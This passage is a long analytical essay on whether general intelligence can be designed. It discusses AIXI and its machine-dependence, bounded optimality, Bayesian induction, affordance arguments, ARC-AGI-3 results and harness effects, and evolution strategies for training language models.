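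The theorem is correct, but its result depends on weighting all the functions equally. Suppose the world is fairly regular, so that each of the two constant functions (all yes or all no) has a probability of 35% and each of the other six has 5%. The copier is then right 80% of the time and the contrarian 20%.

Equal weighting is also an unrealistic assumption about the world. On 100 points there are 2¹⁰⁰ yes/no functions, and fewer than one in 500,000 of them can be described in 80 bits or less. Nearly all the problems in the average are therefore close to pure noise, and nothing could learn them. Real problems must have far more structure, since animals and neural networks can learn some of them. The theorem does imply that a designer has to make assumptions about which problems are likely. Evolution needs such assumptions too, but natural selection builds them in without anyone having to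 state them.

### AIXI, an optimal agent on paper

One way to replace the equal weighting is to treat simple worlds as more likely than complicated ones. Marcus Hutter did this in 2000 when he defined AIXI, which is the clearest example of an optimal design for a general agent. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives a slightly simplified version in one line:

*a*ₖ = arg max over *a*ₖ of Σ over *o*ₖ*r*ₖ … max over *a*ₘ of Σ over *o*ₘ*r*ₘ of [*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ] × Σ over *q* of 2^(−ℓ(*q*))

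The last sum includes only programs *q* for which U(*q*, *a*₁…*a*ₘ) = *o*₁*r*₁…*o*ₘ*r*ₘ.

The agent acts for *m* rounds and is now in round *k*. In each round it takes an action *a*, then receives an observation *o* and a numerical reward *r*. The square brackets contain the total reward from round *k* through round *m*. Each *q* is a computer program that could be the rule the world follows. U is a *universal Turing machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. Given *q* and the agent's actions, it prints the observations and rewards that would follow. The condition on the last sum excludes every program whose output doesn't match the observations and rewards the agent has already received.

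ℓ(*q*) is the length of *q* in bits, so each extra bit halves a program's weight. The other Σ signs sum over the possible observations and rewards, and each "max" reflects the assumption that the agent will choose its best action in that later round. "Arg max" means the action that achieves the maximum, which AIXI then takes.

Suppose one round is left and only two programs fit the past, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter program predicts a reward of 1 from the left lever and nothing from the right. The longer one predicts nothing from the left and a reward of 3 from the right. AIXI pulls the left lever, because 1 × 2⁻¹⁰ is more than 3 × 2⁻¹². If there were more rounds and the left lever gave no reward, the shorter program would no longer fit the past, and AIXI would switch to the right lever.

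*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) calls AIXI optimal in the sense that, with unlimited computation, no agent gets a higher expected reward averaged over all computable worlds, weighted by AIXI's own weights. Another agent may still do better than AIXI in a particular world.

No computer can run AIXI exactly. Evaluating the last sum requires knowing which programs eventually print the right history. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) explains that this means knowing which programs ever halt, the same obstacle that rules out a perfect compiler. Hutter notes that AIXI is still computable in the limit, meaning that a program could keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right action, but nobody could know when it had settled. He also defined a version, AIXI*tl*, that limits the programs'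 length and running time, though he concedes that it is still far too slow to use.

### An optimum that depends on the computer

AIXI is incomputable, but its dependence on the choice of universal machine is a worse problem. The same program can be short on one machine and long on another, just as an idea may take one word in German and ten in English. This hardly matters for pure prediction, because changing the machine changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that agents that act have no such guarantee.

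The proof uses a *dogmatic prior*. A *prior* is the set of probabilities an agent gives its hypotheses before seeing any evidence. A dogmatic prior can be built around any computable way of behaving, such as a robot never leaving its charger. In the robot's case, one possible world is normal while the robot stays put but gives it zero reward forever once it leaves. A suitable choice of universal machine gives this world about 99% of the weight and shares the rest among all the computable worlds as usual.

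While the robot stays at its charger, the threatening world and the ordinary mixture make identical predictions, so the robot never gets evidence against the threat. Leaving offers at most about 1% of the maximum reward, so the robot stays as long as it expects more than that from staying. The robot is AIXI, and it is acting optimally according to its own prior. In another of Leike and Hutter's examples, a dogmatic AIXI predicts only a third of the digits in a binary sequence correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin.

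Leike and Hutter also show that AIXI defined with one universal Turing machine can score close to the minimum on an intelligence test defined with another, and that on tests defined with some machines, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. Hutter's 2012 article had called AIXI optimal in the sense that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Three years later, he and Leike proved that every possible agent is optimal in that sense, because for any agent there is an environment that rewards it and punishes agents that act differently. They conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory", meaning that it depends on the choice of machine.

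Leike and Hutter agree that such a perverse machine is unnatural, but the objection that nobody would choose it is hard to make precise, because nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Requiring that the two machines can run each other's programs with few extra bits doesn't help much. In the 1% example, the dogmatic machine needs only seven extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs.

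Bennett (2025), in *What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, generalises this into an objection to treating intelligence as a property of software. He writes success as *f*₃(*f*₂(*f*₁)), where *f*₁ is the software, *f*₂ the hardware that turns it into behaviour, and *f*₃ the environment, including the people who decide whether it has succeeded. If *f*₂ or *f*₃ changes, software that succeeded before can fail. He calls the idea of a software mind *computational dualism*, after Descartes, who separated mind from body.

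Bennett is right that software has no fixed performance on its own, but engineers don't usually claim that it does. The maker of a car's braking software, for example, specifies the processor, the brakes and the range of road conditions. Bennett's objection rules out a plan for general intelligence that leaves the hardware and environment unspecified, as AIXI does.

### Optimal on a budget

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian had already proposed a definition that treats the hardware as fixed. For a given machine and class of environments, a program is *bounded optimal* if no other program the machine can run does better on average in those environments. A machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must be bounded optimal, but this doesn't tell us how to find it.

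Psychologists apply a similar idea to people. In *resource-rational analysis*, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020, researchers look for the mental strategy that gives the best results, taking into account the time and effort that thinking requires. Suppose a fruit packer judges whether peaches are ripe by pressing them. Each press independently gives the right answer 70% of the time. The packer gains a point for each correct decision and loses one for each mistake. One press per peach earns an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points. Going with the majority of three presses is right 78.4% of the time and earns an average of 0.568 points.

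If each press takes one second and packing takes another, pressing once earns 0.2 points per second and pressing three times earns only 0.14, so the method that looks careless is better. If packing takes ten seconds, pressing three times is better, earning 0.044 points per second compared with 0.036 for pressing once. An observer who ignored time would therefore misjudge a packer who presses once when packing takes one second.

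Some biological systems come close to a calculated optimum. Marc Ernst and Martin Banks (2002) asked people to judge the height of a ridge that they could both see and feel. The statistically best method is to average the two estimates, weighting each in proportion to 1/σ², where σ is its typical error. If the typical error is 3 millimetres for sight and 4 for touch, sight should get 64% of the weight, and the combined error would be 2.4 millimetres. When the researchers made the image noisier, people relied more on touch, and their accuracy was close to the calculated best.

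The genetic code, which translates DNA into the amino acids that make up proteins, is another case. A good code limits the damage when one letter of DNA changes, for instance by substituting a chemically similar amino acid. Stephen Freeland and Laurence Hurst (1998) compared the natural code with a million random alternatives and found only one better. Researchers have since found better codes by deliberately searching for them, so evolutionary tinkering produced a code that is very close to the best possible but not optimal.

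Such analyses can make almost any behaviour look optimal if the researcher chooses the resource limits afterwards. They are convincing when someone measures those limits independently, as Ernst and Banks did by first testing sight and touch separately. But a system can be "non-optimal" in Dehghani's sense and still be about as good as its resources allow.

### Can Bayesian induction be general?

In *Bayesian inference*, a learner gives each hypothesis a probability and, after each observation, raises the probability of those that predicted it well. AIXI is Bayesian. Dehghani wrote in 2017 that his account of intelligence opposes every attempt to formalise intelligence as induction, and that Bayesian methods cannot achieve the "(non-optimal) generality" it needs. He cited only "the reasons mentioned above", meaning context, feedback and trial and error. Dehghani and Levin were more specific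 in 2024, arguing that Bayesian inference relies on "predefined priors", which limit exploration and adaptability.

The usual reply is that a Bayesian can learn priors too. Suppose a shopper thinks it equally likely that a farm fills each egg box with a single colour, brown or white, or mixes the two at random. If she sees one brown egg in a box, she should give the next egg a 75% chance of being brown. She then checks four eggs in each of three other boxes, and in every box the four match. Each match is eight times as likely if the farm sorts its eggs (1/2 against 1/16 for a given colour), so the odds in favour of sorting rise to 512 to 1. These odds are her prior for the next box, so after seeing one brown egg there, she should be 99.9% sure that the second is brown, rather than 75%.

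Both of Dehghani's papers describe Bayesian inference as hierarchical in this way, so the complaint must be about the top level, which does stay fixed. The shopper never considered that the farm might alternate brown and white, so she gave that pattern no probability, and no number of eggs will lead her to it. AIXI avoids this problem by giving every computable world some weight. But the robot at its charger did that too, and its prior stopped it from ever exploring. Leike and Hutter's theorem supports Dehghani and Levin much better than anything in their own paper does.

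How far the support goes depends on the agent and the world. Leike and Hutter note that in some environments where the agent can always recover from its mistakes, a sufficiently patient Bayesian agent eventually acts optimally. They also say that extra exploration alleviates the problem elsewhere. One such method, according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), is Thompson sampling, which adds some trial and error to a Bayesian agent. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. However, an agent that explores may try something fatal.

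Trial and error isn't free of priors either. If variants of an organism reproduce at different rates and nothing mutates, their shares of the population change by

new share = old share × (own fitness / average fitness).

Bayes' rule has the same form, with probabilities in place of shares and how well each hypothesis predicted the data in place of fitness. Mutation adds new variants, which the shopper could not do. But the mutations that can occur depend on what already exists, and this dependence is as much a built-in bias as any prior.

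Large language models provide some evidence on whether a general learner could work in a roughly Bayesian way. They can learn a task from a few examples in their input without any change to their weights, which researchers call *in-context learning*. Genewein and colleagues point out that training a large network to predict sequences can, in principle, yield an approximate Bayesian predictor. Its prior comes from the training data instead of a designer.

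Experiments on small networks fit this fairly well. Allan Raventós and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on straight-line prediction problems. With few training problems, a network acted like a Bayesian who believed those were the only problems. With enough training problems, it came close to the best Bayesian answer for the whole family, including problems it had not been trained on. Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) could predict such networks' outputs throughout training by treating them as a mixture of these two Bayesians, with a penalty for complexity.

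Full-sized language models look less Bayesian. Fabian Falck and colleagues (2024) used a test that any Bayesian must pass when the order of the data doesn't matter. If a model gives heads a 60% chance and then continues the sequence by sampling from its own predictions, its later predictions should still average 60%. In the models they tested, the average often drifted, and they concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

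Even if Falck and colleagues are right, the existence of a general learner that isn't Bayesian wouldn't prove that a Bayesian learner can't be general. The stronger objection to Bayesian induction is that exact inference over a rich set of hypotheses is usually far too slow. Any real system therefore has to approximate it, and in that sense Dehghani is right to expect something non-optimal.

### Designing something that is merely good

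None of this is a reason for a designer to stop. Joel Veness and colleagues started from the AIXI formula and replaced its impossible parts with methods that they understood and that took less computation. They replaced the sum over all programs with a data-compression method that predicts from recent history, and the exhaustive planning with a search that samples promising futures. The resulting agent isn't optimal, and people wrote its learning and planning methods in advance, but according to Hutter it learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker from experience, without being given the rules.

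It is also nowhere near general intelligence. Genewein and colleagues report that brute-force approximations of AIXI need rapidly growing computing power to make steady gains, and that theory of this kind has not been the main driver of modern AI. The designers lacked an approximation that needs little computing power and works on problems much richer than Pac-Man. Proving that no such approximation is optimal wouldn't have told them whether a good enough one exists.

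## Situations that no designer can list in advance

Dehghani's argument needs a premise linking context-dependence to the lack of a blueprint. The candidate with the longest history in AI is that a blueprint would have to cover situations nobody can list. As the pocket calculator example showed, being unable to list the situations rules out a blueprint only if people also can't write rules that cover them.

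### The frame problem

In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes ran into the *frame problem* when they tried to describe actions in formal logic. Suppose a kitchen robot's program contains the facts that a cup is on the table, the cup is blue and the window is shut. It also contains a rule that carrying the cup to the shelf puts the cup on the shelf. After the move, the robot can deduce where the cup is. It can't deduce that the cup is still blue or the window shut, because the rule mentions neither. A programmer could add a rule for everything that each action leaves unchanged, but with 100 actions and 500 facts that could mean nearly 50,000 rules.

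Logicians have largely solved this narrow version by letting the program assume that nothing changes unless a rule implies it. The wider problem of working out which consequences matter remains. If the robot tips a full cup, the floor gets wet, which hardly matters unless someone is about to walk across it. Every action has countless consequences, and a program that checks whether each one matters will never act.

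The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, argued that more rules wouldn't help. A programmer might add a rule that wet floors matter when people are around. To apply it, the program has to recognise which kind of situation it is in, which means picking out the relevant facts, and it needs further rules for that. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because they never start from neutral facts, since their bodies, skills and purposes already make some things stand out.

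He mainly criticised rules that people write down. He later accepted that part of this criticism did not apply to neural networks, since they learn from examples instead of explicit facts, but he doubted that they would generalise as people do unless they were much more like us.

### The uses of a screwdriver

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) use the problem of relevance to argue that no ordinary computer can have general intelligence. Their first premise is that a general intelligence must be able to improvise. They use the psychologist James Gibson's word *affordance* for anything in a creature's surroundings that helps or hinders it in reaching its goals, such as a step that lets you climb or a locked door that keeps you out. Someone who plugs a leaking ceiling with a cork wrapped in a waxy rag has found a new affordance in the cork.

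The second premise is that nobody can list affordances in advance. A screwdriver tightens screws, but it also opens paint tins, wedges doors and scrapes putty off windows. Its uses are indefinite, though perhaps not infinite, because they depend on who is holding it and what that person wants. You also can't deduce one use from another. You can infer that an engine block is heavy from the fact that it makes a good paperweight, but not that its corners would crack a coconut.

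The third premise is that every algorithm works by deduction from an *ontology*, the objects, properties and relations that its designers gave it. A program can combine these in a vast number of ways, as a child can combine Lego bricks. But a child with a cutter and sticky tape can also make pieces that don't fit the Lego system. Roli and colleagues conclude that an algorithm cannot find a use that its ontology didn't already imply, so it cannot be generally intelligent.

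In their view, giving the algorithm a body makes no difference. They imagine a robot that has to open a coconut and has only an engine block, which it is using as a paperweight. By moving at random, the robot may bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp. They ask how it would know that these properties help open the coconut, while the fact that the block can be pushed to the left doesn't. If the solution takes several steps and nothing measurable improves until the last one, the robot can find it only by luck.

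### Finding uses without a list

The third premise is the weak one, because an algorithm can find uses without having a list of them. Kelsey Allen, Kevin Smith and Joshua Tenenbaum showed this in 2020 with a program that solves physical puzzles, such as getting a ball into a target area by dropping one of three oddly shaped objects into the scene. The program has no entry for "lever" or "wedge". It picks an object and a position, roughly simulates what would happen, tries a promising idea and adjusts after a failure. It needed about as many attempts as people did. Its ontology contains shapes, masses and collisions, from which it works out the uses.

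Trained systems have found uses for objects that surprised their designers. In 2019 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among boxes and ramps, rewarding hiders only for staying hidden and seekers only for spotting them. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in. The seekers eventually learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter, which the researchers hadn't realised was possible.

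Roli and colleagues answer cases like this by arguing that an algorithm can do only what it was "(implicitly) set up to do". They make this argument about digital organisms that evolved ways to live off one another in the simulation Avida. The argument depends on what "implicitly" covers. If it covers whatever follows from the simulated physics, then riding on boxes was implicit in the simulation, but cracking coconuts was equally implicit in the physics of engine blocks. A person who thinks of cracking a coconut on an engine block also relies on knowing that hard corners break brittle shells. Roli and colleagues concede that a program with this knowledge could deduce the solution, but they don't count that as discovering a new affordance. By that standard, it isn't clear that people discover many either. If "implicitly" covers only the uses that designers had in mind, the hide-and-seek agents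 are a counterexample.

They could reply that the real world, unlike a simulation, has no fixed set of properties. But a robot with a camera and a learned model of how things move isn't limited to properties that somebody named. To rule out such a robot, they would have to show that organisms do something no algorithm can do, which is what the argument was meant to prove.

Language models can also produce new uses for objects, though not always workable ones. In 2023 Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini asked 256 people and three chatbots for creative uses of a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots' answers scored higher on average, but the best human ideas matched or beat them. These are familiar objects, so the training text probably contained many of the answers. Yufei Tian and colleagues set a harder test with more than 1,600 practical problems, many of which require using an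 object in an unusual way. The models of that time often suggested physically impossible solutions.

### Who sets the problem

Roli and colleagues use a different argument against deep learning. They accept that nobody writes out a trained network's ontology, but they point out that people choose its objective, so the network never decides what to aim for. Organisms maintain and repair their own parts, which makes some things good or bad for them. An algorithm, they argue, has nothing at stake, so it has no goals of its own and therefore no affordances. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) also traces goals to this self-manufacture. In the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), Jaeger discusses the ability to judge which problem is worth solving.

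Part of this argument is that an AI system's actions don't come from the history of its own internal organisation. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected, in *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, that a language model has such a history in its weights and in the text it is processing. This is a fair reply if "history" means memory, but it doesn't answer the point about self-maintenance, because a model's weights don't keep its computer running.

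But the point about self-maintenance has little to do with whether designers can list situations in advance. If AGI means a machine that can learn a very wide range of tasks, it doesn't matter who picks the tasks. Roli and colleagues use a stricter definition from the cognitive scientist Herbert Roitblat, which includes setting one's own goals. In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025), Roitblat argues that current models succeed because people have already turned a messy situation into a well-structured problem, chosen the architecture and collected the data, which leaves the machine with a fairly simple computation. He also notes that you can't tell from a correct answer how a system reached it.

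David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas go further in *Open Ended Intelligence* (2017). Most definitions of intelligence assume an agent, an environment and a goal that are already distinct. Weinbaum and Veitas study how these take shape, so they count forming problems, as well as solving them, as part of intelligence. Parking, for instance, was not a problem before there were cars. If they are right, a designer can't write a complete behavioural specification in advance, let alone a part-level plan. She might still design a process that lets new problems form, but their account is too abstract to use for designing one or for judging whether it works.

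### General within a scope

A designer may not need to provide for every possible situation. Chollet argues that generality is always relative to a scope, and that human intelligence is general only within the range of problems that people tend to face. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a page but bad at finding the longest one, even though the two tasks look similar.

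Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, puts this into mathematics. He defines AGI as a relation between an agent, a family of tasks, the probability of meeting each task, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. One of his requirements, breadth, is

P(performance ≥ *θ*) ≥ 1 − *δ*,

where the probability is over tasks drawn from the chosen mix. With *δ* = 0.05, the agent must reach the standard *θ* on at least 95% of them. If you change the mix, the same agent can pass or fail, so on this definition it makes no sense to call a system an AGI without saying for which tasks.

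He also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix can make an agent fail. The proof takes one task the agent can't do and adds it to the old mix:

new mix = (1 − *η*) × old mix + *η* × failed task.

This works only if *η* is large enough. If an agent fails 1% of the old tasks and is allowed to fail 5%, it stays within its limit until the added task makes up about 4% of the new mix. Majumdar's proof requires *η* to be greater than *δ*, so "arbitrarily small" is an overstatement unless the agent was already at its limit. A designer can leave a margin for tasks she didn't foresee, as bridge engineers do for unexpected loads.

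A designer doesn't need a complete list of situations if she can describe their scope, as the makers of the calculator did. But nobody has a comparably compact description of the situations people deal with.

### A proof that learning is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues claim to prove that learning from examples, in place of the missing description, doesn't get around this difficulty. They imagine an engineer who has a perfect supply of examples of how people behave in many situations. She must find a program, below some maximum length, whose behaviour is human-like at least slightly more often than a random choice would be. They argue that as the situations get more complex, no method can find such a program in a feasible amount of time.

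The proof links her task to another one, which involves a huge deck of cards, each with a situation on the front and a response on the back. Either some short program predicts the backs perfectly, or no short program does better than guessing, and the task is to work out which. If a fast learning method existed, someone could run it on some of the cards and test the resulting program on others. The deck would be the predictable kind if the program beat guessing, and the other kind if it didn't.

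Earlier work in complexity theory implies that telling such decks apart is at least as hard as any problem in NP, a large class of problems whose solutions are easy to check once found. Fitting a school timetable to everyone's constraints is one example. A fast learning method would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

Michael Guerzhoy replied the same year in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*. He objected that the proof allows for any pattern of behaviour, while the engineer has to deal with only one, human behaviour. There is probably no fast method that solves every sudoku of every size, yet people solve the ones in the newspaper. The no-free-lunch theorems have a similar limit, since they concern all possible problems rather than the ones that occur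 in the world. To repair the proof, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases, and also account for the assumptions built into real learning systems, which suit some kinds of data better than others.

Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof as it stands, though it doesn't show that human behaviour is easy to learn. Even if the proof worked, it wouldn't support design over learning, because it assumes nothing about how the method works. It would equally rule out an engineer who studied the same examples and wrote the program by hand in a feasible time.

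### Games without instructions

A more direct approach is to put a system in situations that its developers haven't seen. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes such a test. It consists of 135 simple video games, 110 of them private. Each shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and accepts a few keys or clicks. The system is prompted to win, but not told what winning involves or what the keys do, so it has to find out by playing. The games rely only on a public set of ideas that the designers consider basic, such as objects, simple geometry, simple physics and other creatures with aims.

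The score depends on how many actions a system needs. For each level, it is roughly

(human actions / system's actions)²,

so a system that takes 100 actions where a good human player takes 10 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two people finished. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people can solve each one, not that a typical person can solve them all. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

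Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%, when the foundation released the test in March 2026, according to the paper's April revision. Unfamiliar rules may not have been the only difficulty. *DiG-bench* (2026) reports that the human advantage in efficiency did not reappear in text versions of five of the public games. These versions are only approximate, because some of the original puzzles are essentially spatial.

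OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored far higher in September 2026. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it reached 62.7% with the foundation's standard *harness*, the software that shows a model the game, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember. It reached 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own memory features. With that second harness and its highest reasoning setting, the model needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. EconoTimes (2026) still reported these two scores on 28 October, and a news search found no newer ones.

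Astra's notes are relevant to the claim that an algorithm is limited to the categories its designers supplied. Astra made up a shorthand for each game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a planned sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. In a separate setup that let it run code, it wrote a route-finder for a maze game, then added rules for combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened. Nobody had given it those categories for that game. Roli and colleagues could reply that the categories were implicit in its training, but that would be a very broad use of "implicit".

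So a system can cope with situations that its developers didn't list, at least within a narrow scope. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI, and points out that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike much of the real world. People also designed each game to have a solution, so Roitblat could argue that they still supplied much of the structure. Developers can also prepare a system for a known type of test. ARC Prize suspects that this happened with its earlier puzzles, because Google's Gemini 3 used their standard colour code although the prompt didn't mention it. Astra's score doesn't show how much similar preparation contributed to it.

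The result also doesn't show that anyone could have written a part-level plan for such a system, because Astra's abilities came from training. The evidence on hand-made help is mixed. Researchers at Duke University developed a harness using three of the public games, and the foundation then tried it on others. In a version of one game, it raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but in another the score stayed at 0%. This example suggests that such harnesses sometimes carry over to unseen games but that their designers can't count on it, although the foundation concludes that they don't carry over.

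### One model in two harnesses

Astra's two scores differ mainly because of the harness, not the amount of reasoning. At the highest reasoning setting, it scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with OpenAI's. With reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 35.2% and 96.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how reports, including TNW's own, misleadingly compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard harness. With the standard harness for both models, the rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%.

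In July, OpenAI had tested how the harness affected Sol. After every move, the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only its actions and brief notes. Once the record grew too long, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI changed both settings, so Sol kept its earlier reasoning and summarised old material instead of losing it. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. This is the developer's own account, but the foundation's later results for Astra are consistent with it.

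Barack and Jaegle (2022) would see this as support for their view in *Extended Intelligence* that intelligence belongs to an agent together with its context, never to the agent alone. They compare it to lighting a bulb, which takes a battery, a wire and a socket together. A less radical interpretation is that the standard harness deprived Astra of something it had learned to rely on. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly, and we wouldn't conclude that part of their intelligence was outside them. On that interpretation, 99.9% is the better measure of what Astra can do on these games, and 62.7% measures how well it copes when it has to keep its own notes.

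Either way, the same weights performed very differently in the two harnesses, so a test in one was a poor guide to performance in the other. That fits Dehghani's premise that what a part does depends on its context, and it is a practical example of the problem Cody and colleagues raise about testing components separately. But engineers designed the context that made the difference, using general-purpose memory features that contain no information about any particular game.

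## Feedback from the whole system to its parts

Dehghani's first premise has two halves, context-dependence and non-local feedback. He uses "non-local feedback" in two senses. In the first, a signal about how well the whole system is doing reaches the parts and changes them, as when a restaurant's takings fall and the cooks, waiters and buyers all change what they do. In the second, a large-scale state affects small-scale events, as when a traffic jam makes a driver brake. Neither sense involves action at a distance; the driver, for example, is responding to the car in front.

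### A thousand switches

Dehghani supports trial and error with an example from Ashby, retold as a search for the right positions of 1,000 on/off switches. Suppose each try takes one second. If a single lamp lights only when all 1,000 switches are right, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations to search, or about 10³⁰¹. If every switch has its own lamp, you can go down the row and flip only the wrong ones, which takes around 500 seconds because about half will be wrong. A thousand people, each watching one lamp, could finish in a second.

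All three methods use trial and error and differ only in their feedback, although Dehghani presents the last as showing "the superiority of a trial and error approach". With a single lamp, nobody can tell that 999 switches are already right, so every partial success is lost, whereas separate lamps allow each success to be kept. The example therefore favours local feedback over one signal about the whole, which is awkward for Dehghani's view that intelligence is rooted in non-local feedback.

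The original, in Ashby's *Design for a Brain* (1952), is slightly different. Ashby considered 1,000 "main variables", quantities that describe an animal and its surroundings, each with a one-in-two chance of becoming stable in any given second. He calculated that they would all become stable in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds if they had to succeed at once, about eight minutes if they succeeded one after another, and about half a second if they worked independently. The last two figures are mistakes, since his own formulas, *N*/*p* and 1/*p*, give 2,000 seconds and 2 seconds for *N* = 1,000 and *p* = 1/2. (Two seconds is the average for one variable, and the slowest of the thousand would take about 11.) The mistakes don't affect his point, because the first figure is so much larger than the others.

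A more serious problem for Dehghani is that the fast method works only if the right position for each switch doesn't depend on the others. Ashby wrote that a system divided into independent parts adapts quickly but "cannot represent a complex biological system". In one of his examples, an engine driver closes the throttle by bending his elbow, then moves to the other side of the cab, where the same movement opens it. Whether a signal to the elbow is right depends on where he is standing. If context matters as much as Dehghani says, each switch can't have its own lamp. The egg counter's two weights depend on each other in the same way.

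Ashby also built a machine, the homeostat, that searched for a stable arrangement of four interacting units. When a unit moved too far from its central position, a switch changed the connections, and the switching continued until the whole machine was steady. In one recorded run it succeeded on the fourth attempt. But Ashby admitted that a machine of this kind with as many parts as a brain would have practically no chance of succeeding, and that "we would wait for ever" if people learned that way.

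### From one score to many corrections

When parts interact, a learning system needs a way to turn a result for the whole into a separate change for each part. Researchers call this *credit assignment*. One method is to change all the parts slightly at random, many times, and see which changes tend to go with better results.

The egg counter from the first section started with weights of 2 and 1. For one box it gave an output of 2 when the right answer was 6, a squared error of 16. Suppose we move each weight up or down by 0.1 and try all four combinations:

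| First weight | Second weight | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 1.1 | 2.31 | 13.62 |
| 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.89 | 16.89 |
| 1.9 | 1.1 | 2.09 | 15.29 |
| 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.71 | 18.40 |

The average error is 15.25 with the first weight raised and 16.85 with it lowered, a difference of about 1.6. For the second weight, the averages are 14.45 and 17.65, a difference of 3.2. So both weights should go up, and the second should move twice as far as the first, which is the ratio gradient descent gave. Both weights received the same score, but we could compare it with each weight's changes. A global signal can therefore guide individual parts if the system keeps track of how each one changed.

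*Backpropagation*, the standard way to train neural networks, calculates the corrections from a single run. It starts with the error at the output and works backwards, using each layer's result to calculate the one for the layer before it. The corrections to the egg counter in the first section are an example with two weights.

The two methods need very different amounts of computation. Suppose a network has *d* weights that all matter equally, and we change them all at random in each trial. The change in the score is the sum of *d* effects. For any one weight, its own effect is the signal and the other *d* − 1 effects are noise, with a typical total size of √(*d* − 1) times the signal. Averaging over *N* trials reduces the noise by a factor of √*N*, so it takes about *d* trials for the signal to match the noise. A network with a billion weights would need about a billion trials for each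 round of corrections. Backpropagation computes all billion corrections with about as much computation as running the network three times.

### Evolution strategies on large language models

Random perturbation sounds hopeless for a large language model, but researchers have recently made it work for some purposes. They use *evolution strategies*, which create a population of slightly altered copies of a network, score each copy, and move the weights towards the changes that scored well:

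new weights = old weights + *α* × average of (score × random change),

where *α* is the learning rate. This resembles natural selection in using variation and success, although the copies don't breed and the next generation starts from one averaged network.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied this to seven language models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights. The models had already gone through ordinary training, and the researchers adjusted all their weights to improve them at Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For instance, a player can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Each generation had only 30 altered copies.

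The researchers compared evolution strategies with PPO and GRPO, two widely used forms of reinforcement learning, which make a model more likely to produce answers that earned high rewards. Evolution strategies did better on all seven models. The lead over the best reinforcement-learning result ranged from about 2 percentage points on a Llama model with a billion weights (16.8% against 14.5%) to 28 points on a Qwen model with 3 billion (60.5% against 32.5%). The researchers tuned the reinforcement-learning settings separately for each model but used the same evolution-strategy settings for all seven.

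Thirty copies may be enough for billions of weights because some changes to the weights matter much more than others. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis in which the complexity of searching over weights grew with the square of their number, but estimates like the one above assume that every weight matters about equally. Sadhika Malladi and colleagues argued in 2023 that in an already trained language model, relatively few directions of change have much effect on a new task. If so, the search is much smaller than the number of weights suggests.

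The result also doesn't show that backpropagation is inferior, because PPO and GRPO use it too. In those methods, the reward arrives only at the end of an answer, which makes it hard to estimate which words contributed to it. Qiu and colleagues avoided that problem by having each altered copy always pick its most likely next word, so differences in reward came from the weights alone. Countdown is also a narrow test. *ESSAM* (2026) applies the approach to mathematical reasoning, combining evolution strategies with a method that searches for weights that still perform well after small changes.

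Training a model from scratch this way is much harder, because the starting weights are random and there is no existing ability to adjust. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) attempted it with much larger populations. Storing and applying a different random change to every weight for every copy takes a lot of memory and computation, so the researchers built each large table of changes by multiplying two narrow tables. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, that can reduce 16 million random numbers to 8,000. They report that this made training with large populations about a hundred times faster for models with a billion weights.

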